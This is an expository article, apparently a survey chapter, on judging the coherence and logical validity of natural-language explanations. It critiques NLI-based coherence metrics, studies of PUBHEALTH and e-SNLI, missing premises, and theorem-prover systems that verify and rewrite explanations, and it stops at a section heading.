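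QXR then deletes a small set of statements that includes at least one from each conflict. On benchmarks derived from fact-checking data and conflicting retrieved passages, it kept substantially more valid claims than judging all the statements at once. Deletion helps when merging claims from many documents, but when evaluating a rationale it would only hide the mistake, so the useful output there is the minimal conflicting subset.

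Checking pairs also produces false alarms. Song and colleagues point out that if one flagged pair fails a text, longer texts fail more often even when they are consistent. Suppose an NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction in 2 per cent of consistent pairs, independently each time. The check will then fail about 6 per cent of consistent texts with three sentences (3 pairs) and about 60 per cent of those with ten sentences (45 pairs, 1 − 0.98⁴⁵).

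Song and colleagues therefore trained a small network to score whole sets of statements. It assigns each set *S* an energy *E*(*S*), and a set counts as inconsistent if its energy exceeds a threshold. For a consistent set *S*_C and an inconsistent set *S*_I, the training loss is max(0, *E*(*S*_C) − *E*(*S*_I) + α), which is zero only if the inconsistent set scores higher by at least the margin α. The network significantly outperformed GPT-4o, now an old model. However, the training and test data were short, artificially constructed groups of statements, so it is unclear how well the network would do on ordinary rationales.

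### What the global definitions reward

An argument fails strong global coherence if its premises entail the claim only when taken together. One example is a corrected version of the daffodil argument: "Daffodils are perennial. Perennial plants live for at least three years." Together, but not separately, these sentences entail the claim that a daffodil can live for more than two years. The argument is valid but fails the test, while an explanation that repeats the claim three times passes.

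Weak global coherence has the opposite problem, because an explanation can satisfy it even when its sentences together refute the claim. For example, the claim might be that a turbine has generated as much energy as it took to build, and the explanation might be "It has run for six months. No turbine generates that much energy in its first year." The two sentences together refute the claim, but neither does so alone, so the explanation satisfies weak global coherence.

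Both definitions also fail when the label is "false", because a good rationale for that label contradicts the claim. Kotonya and Toni worked around this by treating contradictions as neutral when the claim was labelled "false". *Tell Me Why* adopts the same rule and illustrates it with the claim that four children died immediately after a coronavirus vaccination. The explanation includes a sentence stating that this claim is false, and the rule changes that sentence's relation to the claim from contradiction to neutral.

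This rule prevents good rationales from failing the weak test, but it excuses every contradiction when the label is "false", so no explanation of a claim with that label can fail. About 30 per cent of the claims in PUBHEALTH, the dataset that Kotonya and Toni built for the study, have that label. The rule does not help with strong global coherence, which requires each sentence to entail the claim. A true sentence cannot entail a false claim, so an explanation of why a claim is false can be strongly coherent only if every sentence in it is false.

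The rule also allows an explanation to entail a false claim. Kotonya and Toni did not want to assume that such an entailment had anything to do with the claim's veracity. *Tell Me Why* prints an output from a fine-tuned model, Vicuna-13B, which was given a claim, the label "false" and a summary of the evidence, and asked to explain the label. The claim was that the Obama administration had shut down Amber Alert, a system for finding abducted children, because of a government shutdown. The model's entire explanation repeated the claim word for word. This text meets the definitions of strong global, weak global and local coherence.

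A better approach is to compare the explanation with the verdict. The label "true" means that the claim holds, and "false" means that its negation holds. The weak property would then require the explanation's sentences, taken together, not to contradict the verdict. For "unproven", they should entail neither the claim nor its negation. For "mixture", we would first have to split the claim into its true and false parts. The strong property would require the sentences to jointly entail the verdict, which is validity.

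### The PUBHEALTH study

Kotonya and Toni tested their three definitions on explanations from three sources. Journalists wrote the "gold" explanations. Two models generated the rest: ExplainerFC, trained on material from outside public health, and ExplainerFC-Expert, trained on PUBHEALTH itself. Five people judged the explanations for 25 randomly chosen claims, and three NLI models judged the explanations for the whole test set. One NLI model used decomposable attention (DA), an older and simpler design, and the other two were versions of the language model RoBERTa. SNLI and MNLI are the collections of sentence pairs used to train the NLI models. The table gives the percentage of explanations that satisfied each property.

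| Explanations | Judge | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | People | 76.80 | 98.40 | 65.60 |
| Gold | DA, SNLI | 8.72 | 87.61 | 55.20 |
| Gold | RoBERTa, SNLI | 1.28 | 75.87 | 52.12 |
| Gold | RoBERTa, MNLI | 2.66 | 87.52 | 54.84 |
| ExplainerFC | People | 53.60 | 88.80 | 58.10 |
| ExplainerFC | DA, SNLI | 8.26 | 89.45 | 51.32 |
| ExplainerFC | RoBERTa, SNLI | 0.46 | 76.42 | 48.01 |
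| ExplainerFC | RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.73 | 84.59 | 50.20 |
| ExplainerFC-Expert | People | 60.40 | 76.80 | 59.30 |
| ExplainerFC-Expert | DA, SNLI | 7.61 | 89.72 | 64.60 |
| ExplainerFC-Expert | RoBERTa, SNLI | 0.64 | 76.15 | 60.07 |
| ExplainerFC-Expert | RoBERTa, MNLI | 2.48 | 84.04 | 62.43 |

People judged 76.8 per cent of the gold explanations to have strong global coherence, while the NLI models classified only 1.3 to 8.7 per cent as having it. Kotonya and Toni conclude that entailment is a poor approximation for this property, but they define the property as entailment, so the human figure is more suspect than the models'. Only about 52 per cent of PUBHEALTH claims are labelled "true". If the journalists' sentences are mostly true, few explanations of the other claims can have the property, so at most about half of all the explanations should have it, unless the sample of 25 included unusually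 many true claims.

The people were probably judging something different from what the NLI models measured. One of the paper's sample questions is which label the reader would give the claim, "taking into account the entire explanation", while the NLI models compared the claim with one sentence at a time.

Kotonya and Toni call NLI a reliable approximation for weak global and local coherence, but say a larger human study is needed to verify this. The human and model percentages are indeed closer for these two properties, but people and models rank the three sets of explanations differently. On weak global coherence, people put the gold explanations first and ExplainerFC-Expert last, 21.6 points apart. Two of the NLI models put the gold explanations last. The third agrees with the human order, but its scores are all within 3.5 points of each other. On local coherence, people put the gold explanations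 first, whereas all three NLI models put ExplainerFC-Expert first, about 8 to 9 points ahead of the gold explanations. Both RoBERTa models do reproduce the human order on strong global coherence, where NLI is supposedly a poor approximation, but their percentages there correspond to only a handful of explanations.

Even similar averages would not show that people and models agree about individual texts. If people pass 65.6 per cent of explanations and a model passes 54.8 per cent, their judgements could still be independent, in which case the two would agree on about half of the explanations.

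The human ranking is also uncertain. With 25 claims, each is worth 4 percentage points, and the three sets are only 7.5 points apart on local coherence. The raters also often disagreed. The next table gives the percentage agreement for questions with two, three and four possible answers, followed by Randolph's κ, which corrects for chance. The formula is κ = (*A* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*), where *A* is the observed agreement and *k* is the number of possible answers. Random answers would give 0, and perfect agreement would give 1.

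| Explanations | Two answers | Three answers | Four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 62% (0.24) | 65.6% (0.48) | 54.4% (0.39) |
| ExplainerFC | 53.2% (0.06) | 44.8% (0.17) | 34% (0.12) |
| ExplainerFC-Expert | 68% (0.36) | 62.7% (0.44) | 40% (0.20) |

The sample question about contradictions is a yes-or-no question, and for ExplainerFC, agreement on two-answer questions was barely better than chance. The wording may have contributed, since the question asks whether any "sentences or phrases" disagree. In the paper's sample item, the explanation is a single sentence, in which Rhode Island officials report a second mosquito testing positive for a virus and call this the first human case in over two years. A rater may well see a conflict between a mosquito and a human case, but an NLI model that compares sentences would have only one sentence to work with.

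### Two later studies

Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RU22Fact*, used the same three properties on claims about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Five people judged reference explanations and explanations from three language models for 100 samples. Zeng and colleagues repeat the 2020 conclusion that NLI models are reliable for weak global and local coherence but poor for strong global coherence.

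Their results support this for only one of their two NLI models. People found weak global coherence in 96.6 per cent of the reference explanations and local coherence in 93.4 per cent. The figures were 95.0 and 90.0 per cent with RoBERTa, but 60.2 and 60.4 per cent with BERT, an earlier model trained on the same sentence pairs. BERT was more than 30 points below people on both properties for all four sets of explanations. RoBERTa's closeness to the human figures is less impressive than it looks, because a program that passed every text as coherent would have been within 10 points of them.

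*Tell Me Why* returns to PUBHEALTH. The original code for the metrics was unpublished, so the researchers wrote their own and added a newer NLI model, trained on several collections of sentence pairs. With that model, 22.0 per cent of the gold explanations had strong global coherence, 93.0 per cent had weak global coherence and 75.2 per cent had local coherence. The highest NLI figure for their local coherence in 2020 was 55.2 per cent. The choice of NLI model mattered even more for some generated texts. One set of explanations by Vicuna-13B scored between 6.7 and 43.5 per cent on local coherence, depending on which of four NLI models was used.

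People in that study rated internal consistency from 0 to 4, where a lower score means that statements contradict each other. A sample of 52 gold explanations averaged 3.92, although the newer NLI model had flagged a contradiction in about a quarter of the gold explanations. Most of these were presumably false alarms. Fact-checkers often report a false claim before denying it. For example, "People on Twitter said the system was shut down" does not contradict "The system kept running", but a model that fails to account for "People on Twitter said" will label them contradictory.

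Local coherence had almost no correlation with the human consistency ratings (−0.004 when models explained a given label, −0.027 when they also predicted it). A high correlation was unlikely because people gave nearly every text the top rating. Still, the result gives no reason to use the metric to identify explanations that people would find inconsistent.

### The metric Coh

In 2024, Kotonya and Toni also proposed a metric for Definition 5:

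Coh(**E**) = (1/*N*′) Σ ¬contr(*P*′, *ŷ*) · ¬contr(*P*′, **X**)

The sum runs over the subsets *P*′ of the explanation's propositions, and *N*′ is the number of subsets. The function contr is 1 if its two arguments contradict each other and 0 otherwise. A subset therefore scores 1 if it contradicts neither the prediction *ŷ* nor the input **X**, and Coh is the average score.

This is not what Definition 5 describes. The definition asks whether the propositions contradict each other, and the metric compares them with the prediction and the input. Suppose we add "Daffodils grow from bulbs" and "Daffodils do not grow from bulbs" to the corrected daffodil argument, and the evidence does not mention bulbs. The list now violates Definition 5. But neither statement conflicts with the verdict or the evidence, so an NLI model would probably find no contradiction and Coh would be 1. (In classical logic,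 contradictory premises entail everything, including the negation of the verdict, so a strictly logical contr would notice.)

The average is also hard to interpret. If one proposition contradicts the evidence by itself, so does every subset that contains it. That is half of all subsets, so Coh is 0.5 whether the explanation has three propositions or thirty. With *b* such propositions, Coh is 2⁻ᵇ. If *k* propositions contradict the evidence only jointly, Coh is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.875 for three propositions and over 0.999 for ten. A rationale whose propositions contradict its own verdict only through a long argument therefore gets a nearly perfect score.

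Refuted claims are a problem here too, because the input includes the claim and, by Definition 1, the explanation includes the prediction. If the prediction is that the claim is false, it contradicts the input, and so does every subset containing the prediction. Coh can then be at most 0.5, however good the explanation is.

Three separate yes-or-no tests of the whole list would be simpler. They would check whether the list is consistent with itself, with the evidence (leaving out the claim), and with the verdict. Ten propositions would need three tests instead of 2,048, and a failed test would show the kind of conflict. A search like QXR's could then find the sentences responsible.

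### Other meanings of coherence

In research on step-by-step reasoning, a step can be incoherent without contradicting anything. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, uses "coherence" to mean how well a step follows from what the text has already stated. "Daffodils are perennial, so a daffodil can live for more than two years" leaves out the fact that perennials can live that long. By the survey's definition, the conclusion would be incoherent at that point, but still valid if it can eventually be deduced from what came before. Many of the works the survey reviews treat coherence as a kind of validity instead.

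Coherence can also mean that a text reads as a connected story. Cedro and Martens measure this continuity with perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts the text. They shuffle the sentences and divide the change in perplexity by the original perplexity, so a rise from 20 to 25 gives 0.25. A list of unrelated facts should score close to zero, because its order hardly matters. Coherence under Definition 5 doesn't depend on order, so shuffling a rationale leaves it unchanged.

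Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, divide coherence into three parts and have a language model rate each from 1 to 5. Structural coherence measures whether the explanation considers reasonable alternative moves, conceptual coherence measures whether it uses chess concepts correctly and invents nothing, and fluency measures the quality of the language. Their chess model scored 3.51 for structural coherence, 2.76 for conceptual coherence and 4.45 for fluency. The low conceptual score reflects errors about chess, which Definition 5 would detect only if they contradicted something else in the explanation.

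In the philosopher Paul Thagard's 1989 theory of explanatory coherence, coherence means more than freedom from contradiction. Propositions cohere if one helps to explain the other, or if they jointly explain something else, and they "incohere" if they contradict each other. The more hypotheses an explanation requires, the more weakly each coheres with what it explains, so the theory favours simple explanations. Observations have some credibility of their own. Thagard's program ECHO turns the propositions into a network, with positive links for coherence and negative links for incoherence, and repeatedly adjusts each proposition's value until the values settle. It then accepts the propositions with positive values. Thagard applied it to scientific disputes such as the one between the oxygen and phlogiston theories of combustion.

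The statements about Alan Turing satisfy Definition 5, but by Thagard's standard they hardly cohere, because none of them explains another. A network containing both the oxygen and phlogiston hypotheses violates Definition 5, but Thagard's theory normally starts from such networks, since it is meant for choosing which of the conflicting hypotheses to accept.

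## Validity and missing premises

A rationale can be free of contradiction even if its conclusion does not follow from the rest of it. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is valid but unsound: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and so all toasters are time-travel devices. Another of its examples, evidently written while John Paul II was alive, contains only true statements but is invalid: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and so he is a pope. The conclusion does not follow because someone who is not a pope, such as a gardener, could also live there. Someone who checks a rationale's facts sentence by sentence will miss this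 kind of fault.

### Valid steps and valid wholes

A rationale can be valid as a whole even if its steps are not. One example is "This turbine repaid its energy in two years. So it stands in Denmark. So it repaid its energy in less than three years." Neither conclusion follows from the sentence just before it, but the last sentence follows from the first. If every step is valid, and each starts only from stated premises or earlier conclusions, the whole is valid too. Checking the steps is therefore the stricter test, and it also shows where the reasoning fails.

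Kotonya and Toni's properties for deductive explanations do not include validity. All of them except coherence concern how the arrows are arranged. Kotonya and Toni could hardly have included validity while leaving the relation *R* abstract, because an arrow could then mean "happened earlier than", and a step of that kind is neither valid nor invalid.

To add validity, we have to interpret the arrows as entailment. For each proposition *p*, let In(*p*) be the set of propositions with an arrow to *p*. The explanation is valid step by step if In(*p*) ⊨ *p* for every *p* with at least one incoming arrow. Propositions without incoming arrows are the premises, which must be true but need not follow from anything.

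The original daffodil chain fails this test at its first arrow. The corrected argument, with both premises pointing to the claim, passes. The test considers all incoming propositions together, which is necessary for linked premises, but it can therefore miss a bad argument when a good one supports the same claim. If two premises already entail the claim, adding an irrelevant third doesn't change the result, because extra premises never make a valid argument invalid. The test also needs a separate rule against circular arguments, since two statements with the same meaning entail each other.

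### Explanation Entailment Verification

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, checked explanations that people had written or assembled for three datasets. Researchers train models on these explanations and judge model-written explanations against them. WorldTree and QASC contain multiple-choice science questions, and each QASC explanation combines two facts from a fixed collection. e-SNLI contains sentence pairs like the one about the race dog, each usually explained in a single sentence.

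Explanation Entailment Verification first recasts each item as premises and a conclusion. For a multiple-choice question, the conclusion is the question with the correct answer filled in, and the premises are the explanation plus any background in the question. For e-SNLI, the procedure uses only pairs in which the first sentence is supposed to entail the second. The first sentence and the explanation are the premises, and the second sentence is the conclusion.

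An annotator then translates everything by hand into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if". Verbs become events with participants, so "*x* affects *y*" becomes "there is an event of affecting in which *x* acts and *y* undergoes the effect". Finally, the annotator decides whether the premises entail the conclusion and chooses one of five classes:

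- Valid and non-redundant: the conclusion follows, and it needs every premise.
- Valid, but redundant premises: the conclusion follows, but some premises are unnecessary or one of them simply repeats it.
- Missing plausible premise: the argument is invalid, but a reasonable extra premise would make it valid.
- Logical error: the argument is invalid, apparently because the writer confused "and" with "or" or "some" with "all", or reversed an implication.
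- No discernible argument: the argument is invalid, with no obvious repair and no simple error.

One WorldTree question is about which bean plant trait is not affected by changes in the environment: leaf colour, seed type, bean production or plant height. The correct answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Its other sentences state that bean plants are plants, plants are organisms and "trait" means "characteristic".

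A simplified notation is enough to show the gaps. For a trait *w*, let *A*(*w*) mean that *w* is acquired, *E*(*w*) that the environment affects *w*, and *C*(*w*) that a change in the environment affects *w*. We need to conclude ¬*C*(seed type).

The explanation gives us ¬*A*(seed type) and the rule *A*(*w*) → *E*(*w*). The conclusion ¬*E*(seed type) does not follow from these, because the rule covers only acquired traits. Deriving it requires the converse, *E*(*w*) → *A*(*w*), which means that the environment affects *only* acquired traits. Valentino and colleagues consider this a fair reading, since everyday generalisations are often vague about the direction of an implication.

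But the question is about changes in the environment, so the argument also needs the premise *C*(*w*) → *E*(*w*), meaning that if a change in the environment affects a trait, the environment affects it. The writer seems to have forgotten this premise. With it, ¬*C*(seed type) follows. Valentino and colleagues classify the explanation as missing a plausible premise.

They treat adding "only" as interpreting an existing sentence, but count the rule about changes as a new premise. A stricter annotator could have classified the explanation as a logical error, since the definition of that class includes reversing an implication.

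### How many human explanations are valid

The table gives the percentage of explanations in each class.

| Class | e-SNLI | WorldTree | QASC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 31.37 | 12.24 | 17.65 | 20.42 |
| Valid, but redundant premises | 31.37 | 26.53 | 7.84 | 21.91 |
| Missing plausible premise | 17.65 | 38.78 | 21.57 | 26.00 |
| Logical error | 9.80 | 6.12 | 17.65 | 11.19 |
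| No discernible argument | 9.80 | 16.33 | 35.29 | 20.47 |
| All invalid classes | 37.25 | 61.23 | 74.51 | 57.66 |

(The paper's running text gives QASC's invalid share as 62.74 per cent, but in its table that figure is e-SNLI's valid share.)

The study sampled 100 explanations per dataset, but the percentages are consistent with 49 explanations from WorldTree and 51 from each of the others. With 49 explanations, the margin of error on WorldTree's 61 per cent is about 14 points, so it is not certain that most WorldTree explanations are invalid. The result for QASC is much more certain. The average gives equal weight to three very different datasets and would change with a different choice of datasets.

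Two annotators, both researchers in the field, independently classified some of the explanations. They chose the same class in 70 per cent of cases for WorldTree and QASC and 75 per cent for e-SNLI. With five classes, Randolph's κ is about 0.63 and 0.69 respectively. They agreed much more than the annotators in the 2020 coherence study, but they still disagreed in more than a quarter of cases overall, even though they were specialists working with formal translations.

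The e-SNLI figures make the explanations look better than they are. In one item, the premise is that four people are bandaging a head wound, and the conclusion is that people are bandaging an injured head. The conclusion follows from the premise alone, so any explanation would have counted as valid, even an irrelevant one. Half of the valid e-SNLI explanations are classed as redundant, and Valentino and colleagues say that these often just repeat the conclusion.

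Translation into logic can also make an argument look less complete than it is. "A woman is playing the violin" entails "a woman is playing an instrument" because of what "violin" means. But in first-order logic "violin" is only a symbol, so the inference fails without the added premise that a violin is an instrument. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier refuses to call such additions missing premises. If Al is older than Bill and Bill is older than Charlie, then Al must be older than Charlie, and nobody has to state that "older than" is transitive. Some of the gaps that a formal check finds may therefore be only unstated word meanings.

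### Leaving out what the reader knows

Of the 87 explanations in the invalid classes, 39 were missing only a plausible premise. Valentino and colleagues attribute such gaps to people's tendency to take some relevant world knowledge for granted. One can object that good explainers do this too, so strict validity is the wrong standard. The e-SNLI instructions even encouraged some omissions. According to *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021), annotators were told not to explain parts that the two sentences share word for word, although they were also told to write self-contained explanations.

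Enthymemes, or arguments with an unstated premise, are common. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a program to rewrite 3,175 arguments as full lists of premises. The arguments came from debating handbooks, newspaper columns, language models and other sources. The lists averaged about eight premises, and a language model classified 41 per cent of the premises as implicit in the original arguments.

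The writer may not have had the missing premise in mind. In *Enthymematic Arguments*, Hitchcock (1985) recalls concluding that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, without being aware of leaving anything out. He prefers to think of the unstated assumption as a rule of inference, much like Toulmin's warrant, and distrusts any theory on which most ordinary arguments are incomplete.

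Requiring writers to state every such rule would also lead to a regress, which Govier illustrates with Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts *A*, *B* and "if *A* and *B*, then *Z*", but will not accept *Z* until Achilles adds the premise that *Z* follows from all of these. The longer argument then needs another such premise, and so on. At some point a reader has to make an inference without a stated rule that permits it.

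The five classes address the objection by separating invalid explanations that a plausible premise would repair from the rest. If we count those explanations as acceptable, the average failure rate drops from 57.66 to about 32 per cent. Even then, it matters which premise the writer left out. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) discusses a tweet whose writer does not want a COVID vaccine because she would like to have babies some day. The unstated premise, presumably that the vaccine would prevent this, is false and is the only part of the argument that needs checking. The most doubtful assumption in the windmill rationale, that "a windmill" means windmills in general, was also unstated.

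### How charity can make any argument valid

The reply depends on limiting what we may add, because any argument becomes valid if we add the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Hitchcock calls this the argument's associated conditional. His example is "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia." It becomes valid once we add the premise that if the sum is right, so is the claim about Ulan Bator. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a true second half is true, so the expanded argument is also sound. But we can only show that the added premise is true by showing that the conclusion is true.

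An automatic repair system can have the same problem. Ryu and colleagues compared their program with an earlier one, AAR, which revises a reconstruction until a logic solver finds it valid. Both programs achieved 100 per cent validity on the test arguments, whereas language models without such a loop achieved between 39 and 81 per cent. A language model judged which program's reconstruction better preserved the original argument, and chose AAR's in only 21.4 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. AAR had turned about 81 per cent of the inductive arguments, which generalise from cases, into deductive ones.

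Ryu and colleagues therefore also check that a reconstruction represents the premises accurately and includes all the necessary premises but no unnecessary ones. Their program checks for fallacies first, and if it finds a formal one, such as affirming the consequent, it skips the validity check and leaves the argument invalid. An evaluator of rationales must likewise leave fallacies unrepaired, since repairing them would hide the fault.

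Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, allows the associated conditional because he thinks some arguments really do depend on it. However, he ranks it as the least charitable repair, to be used only after ruling out all others. This ranking prevents the most trivial repairs but does not establish whether one that looks better is acceptable.

Hitchcock's test for this is to generalise the associated conditional over the terms that occur in both premise and conclusion, and then look for a counterexample. For example, suppose someone argues that the contraceptive Depo-Provera is safe because it is effective. The generalised assumption is that every effective contraceptive is safe, which is false because the Dalkon Shield was effective but not safe.

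The same method exposes a weakness in the repaired bean-plant argument. Replacing "seed type" with "height" gives this argument: height is an inherited characteristic of plants, inherited characteristics are not acquired, and the environment affects only acquired ones, so changes in the environment do not affect height. The conclusion is false, even by the question's own assumption that such changes affect height. Yet height is a standard example of an inherited trait, as in Mendel's tall and dwarf peas. So either the environment affects some characteristics that are not acquired, or a characteristic can be both inherited and acquired. Charitably adding "only" helped make the argument valid, but the argument is probably still unsound.

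Govier objects that a generalisation may go well beyond what the writer meant, and is easier to attack than the original inference. She also objects to making arguments valid before judging them. If every argument ends up valid, we can criticise only the premises, and can no longer use logic to tell good arguments from bad ones. She argues that we should add a premise only where an argument has a gap by the standards of its own type, and that arguments from analogy or past cases are not meant to be deductive.

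Some arguments cannot be made valid by adding a believable premise. An example from Lander University's philosophy pages is "Mary does well because she pays attention." To make this valid, we would have to add that all attentive people do well, which is false. "Many attentive people do well" is believable, but it does not make the argument valid. Many rationales in fact-checking are like this, because the evidence makes a verdict likely but does not prove it. Calling them invalid is correct, but we learn little about how good they are.

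Language models make the choice of premise harder because they can write one on request. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) asked a model for chains of premises leading from a stated reason to a given claim, and for other chains leading away from that claim. They used a program to test whether the claim followed. On a benchmark of everyday arguments, the claim passed this test in 27.6 per cent of cases with no added premise, 29.2 per cent with the benchmark's own correct premise, and 56.0 per cent with three steps written by the model. The test is loose because the program treats similar phrases as equivalent. On a second benchmark, of short stories, the ending passed in about half of the cases with nothing added to the opening.

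One story begins with Jane, a professor who teaches piano, and ends with her spending the morning over coffee and a book. "None of Jane's students had a lesson that day" fits the ending, while "two of Jane's students were early for their lessons" does not. The opening gives no reason to prefer either. An evaluator who chooses the first because it leads to the right ending has assumed what the explanation was supposed to show.

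Reporting the repair is therefore more useful than reporting only "valid" or "invalid". A reader who sees "valid if the vaccine prevents pregnancy" knows what to look up, and two evaluators who propose different repairs can compare them. Evaluators should reject a repair that only restates the inference, and should check any other repair against the evidence, as they would a stated premise.

### Excluding the wrong answers

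A contrastive explanation says why one thing is the case rather than another. Valentino and colleagues asked annotators to mark multiple-choice questions that had more than one plausible answer and an explanation that did not favour the correct one. The annotators marked 26.53 per cent of the WorldTree items and 49.02 per cent of the QASC items. At least as many items would fail a stricter test that required the explanation to entail that the other answers are wrong.

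The bean-plant explanation fails the stricter test. To exclude leaf colour, it would have to establish *C*(leaf colour), meaning that a change in the environment affects leaf colour. This requires the premise that leaf colour is acquired, which the explanation leaves out. It also requires *A*(*w*) → *E*(*w*), the original direction of the rule that Valentino and colleagues reversed, and *E*(*w*) → *C*(*w*), the reverse of the premise they added. Excluding the wrong answers therefore requires the converses of the two rules used to support the right one.

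An explanation can also be valid without being contrastive. In one QASC question about what plants require for reproduction, the correct answer is "animals", and the other options include energy, nutrients and sunlight. Even a flawless proof that plants require animals would not show that they don't require energy. The fault lies mainly in the question, because QASC's wrong answers were generated automatically to make the questions hard for language models, and some turned out to be plausible.

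In fact-checking, the alternatives are the other verdicts. "True" and "false" exclude each other, so a valid argument for one also rules out the other. On a finer scale, an explanation has to give reasons against several verdicts. In the Snopes explanation about Alan Turing, the statement that the post got most of the facts right counts against "False" but doesn't rule out "True". The lack of evidence that Turing inspired the Apple logo counts against "True", so a summary that dropped it would no longer explain why the verdict was only "Mostly True".

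## Checking validity by translation into logic

Annotators in the study by Valentino and colleagues translated every explanation into logic by hand, which is too slow for checking large numbers of rationales. Language models can now do the translating, a task known as autoformalization. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, then tries to derive the conclusion from the translated premises. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents Explanation-Refiner, a system that combines the two steps and rewrites explanations that fail the check. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, Faithful-Refiner.

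As in the hand-annotated study, each item consists of a premise *p*, a conclusion *h* and an explanation *E*. The explanation is valid if *p* and *E* together entail *h*. To test this, Faithful-Refiner translates the sentences into logical formulas, checks the formulas' syntax and consistency, and searches for a proof. If it finds none, it uses the failed step as feedback to rewrite the explanation.

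### From a sentence to a formula

Faithful-Refiner first has a language model work out the grammar of each sentence. In "The father and son kicked the ball", "the father and son" is the subject and "the ball" is the object. The verb becomes an event, as in the hand translations. The subject supplies the event's agents, and the object supplies its patient, the thing acted on. Apart from the order of its parts, the result is this formula:

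∃*e* ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* (Kicked(*e*) ∧ Agent(*e*, *x*) ∧ Father(*x*) ∧ Agent(*e*, *y*) ∧ Son(*y*) ∧ Patient(*e*, *z*) ∧ Ball(*z*))

In words, there are a father, a son, a ball and a kicking event in which the father and the son kick the ball.

In this notation every detail is a separate condition, so a prover can drop the ones it doesn't need. It can derive "a woman is playing the violin" from a sentence about a smiling woman who plays the violin in front of a turquoise background just by dropping the conditions for the smile and the background. It also needs the rule ∀*x* (Violin(*x*) → Instrument(*x*)) to derive "a woman is playing an instrument".

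The kicking formula is weaker than the sentence, although Quan and colleagues say it captures all the relevant meaning. It does not require that the son be the father's son, or even that they be two different people. Every father is also somebody's son, so the formula is true if one father kicks a ball by himself. This is harmless if the conclusion is that somebody kicked a ball, but a valid argument that two people did will fail the check.

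The formulas then go to Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. It rejects them if, for example, a bracket is missing or a symbol applies to a person in one formula and to an event in another. The language model receives the error message and has up to five attempts to fix the problem. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, removing this step reduced the number of WorldTree explanations that the system eventually verified from 73 to 46 out of 100.

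### Why consistency comes first

Before looking for a proof of the conclusion, the system checks the premises for contradictions, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the premises include "turbine 7 stands in Denmark" and "turbine 7 does not stand in Denmark". The first premise implies "turbine 7 stands in Denmark or daffodils are made of gold", since an "or" statement is true if either half is. The second premise rules out the first half of that statement, so daffodils must be made of gold. A prover could give a correct proof of any other claim in the same way.

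Faithful-Refiner therefore replaces *h* with "False", a formula that can never be true, and runs the prover. If the prover succeeds, the premises contradict each other, and a proof of *h* from them would be worthless. If it fails, the premises are probably consistent, though the prover may have run out of time before finding a contradiction.

Such contradictions are easy to miss. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, another formal proof language. For one theorem, a language model translated the formal version back into English, and a second model judged it faithful to the source. But the theorem's assumptions about the completeness and order of a list of numbers contradicted each other, so its proof established nothing. The project's software now replaces the conclusion of each finished proof with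 an arbitrary symbol. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

When Faithful-Refiner finds a contradiction, it has the language model revise the formulas. This is appropriate if the translation introduced the contradiction, but not if the rationale itself is contradictory. An evaluator therefore has to check the English sentences for contradictions before changing any formulas.

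### Proof search and rewriting

If the premises seem consistent, Isabelle passes the problem to several automatic provers, and a proof from any of them is enough. If none of them succeeds, the language model lists the main propositions in the explanation and the "if" statements that connect them, and an ordinary program derives further "if" statements. For example, "if it is raining, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, the children cannot play outside" give "if it is raining, the children cannot play outside". The language model uses these to outline a proof, and the provers attempt each step separately to find where the argument fails.

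In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a man and a woman sitting on a park bench, the conclusion is "People outside", and the explanation is that a man and woman are at the park. The provers complete the first two steps but cannot derive "people" and "outside", because no formula connects "man" with "people" or "park" with "outside". The language model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation to fill the gap, and the system tries again, for up to ten rounds. This feedback has to be specific. When Quan and colleagues told GPT-4o only that the proof had failed, the number of verified WorldTree explanations fell from 56 to 17.

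The table gives the percentage of explanations verified before and after rewriting, with 100 items per dataset. All the language models in the table are now old.

| System and language model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 (2024) | 36 → 84 | 12 → 55 | 2 → 37 |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 (2025) | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 (2025) | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 |

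The first figure in each cell is for the explanations as people wrote them, and it depends heavily on the translation. Using the same language model on the same e-SNLI explanations, the older system verified 25 per cent and the newer one 41 per cent. On WorldTree, Faithful-Refiner initially verified only 7 per cent, whereas annotators working by hand had judged about 39 per cent valid. The two samples may differ, but many of the program's failures probably occurred because it did not translate a valid argument correctly.

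### Is the rewritten explanation still the same one?

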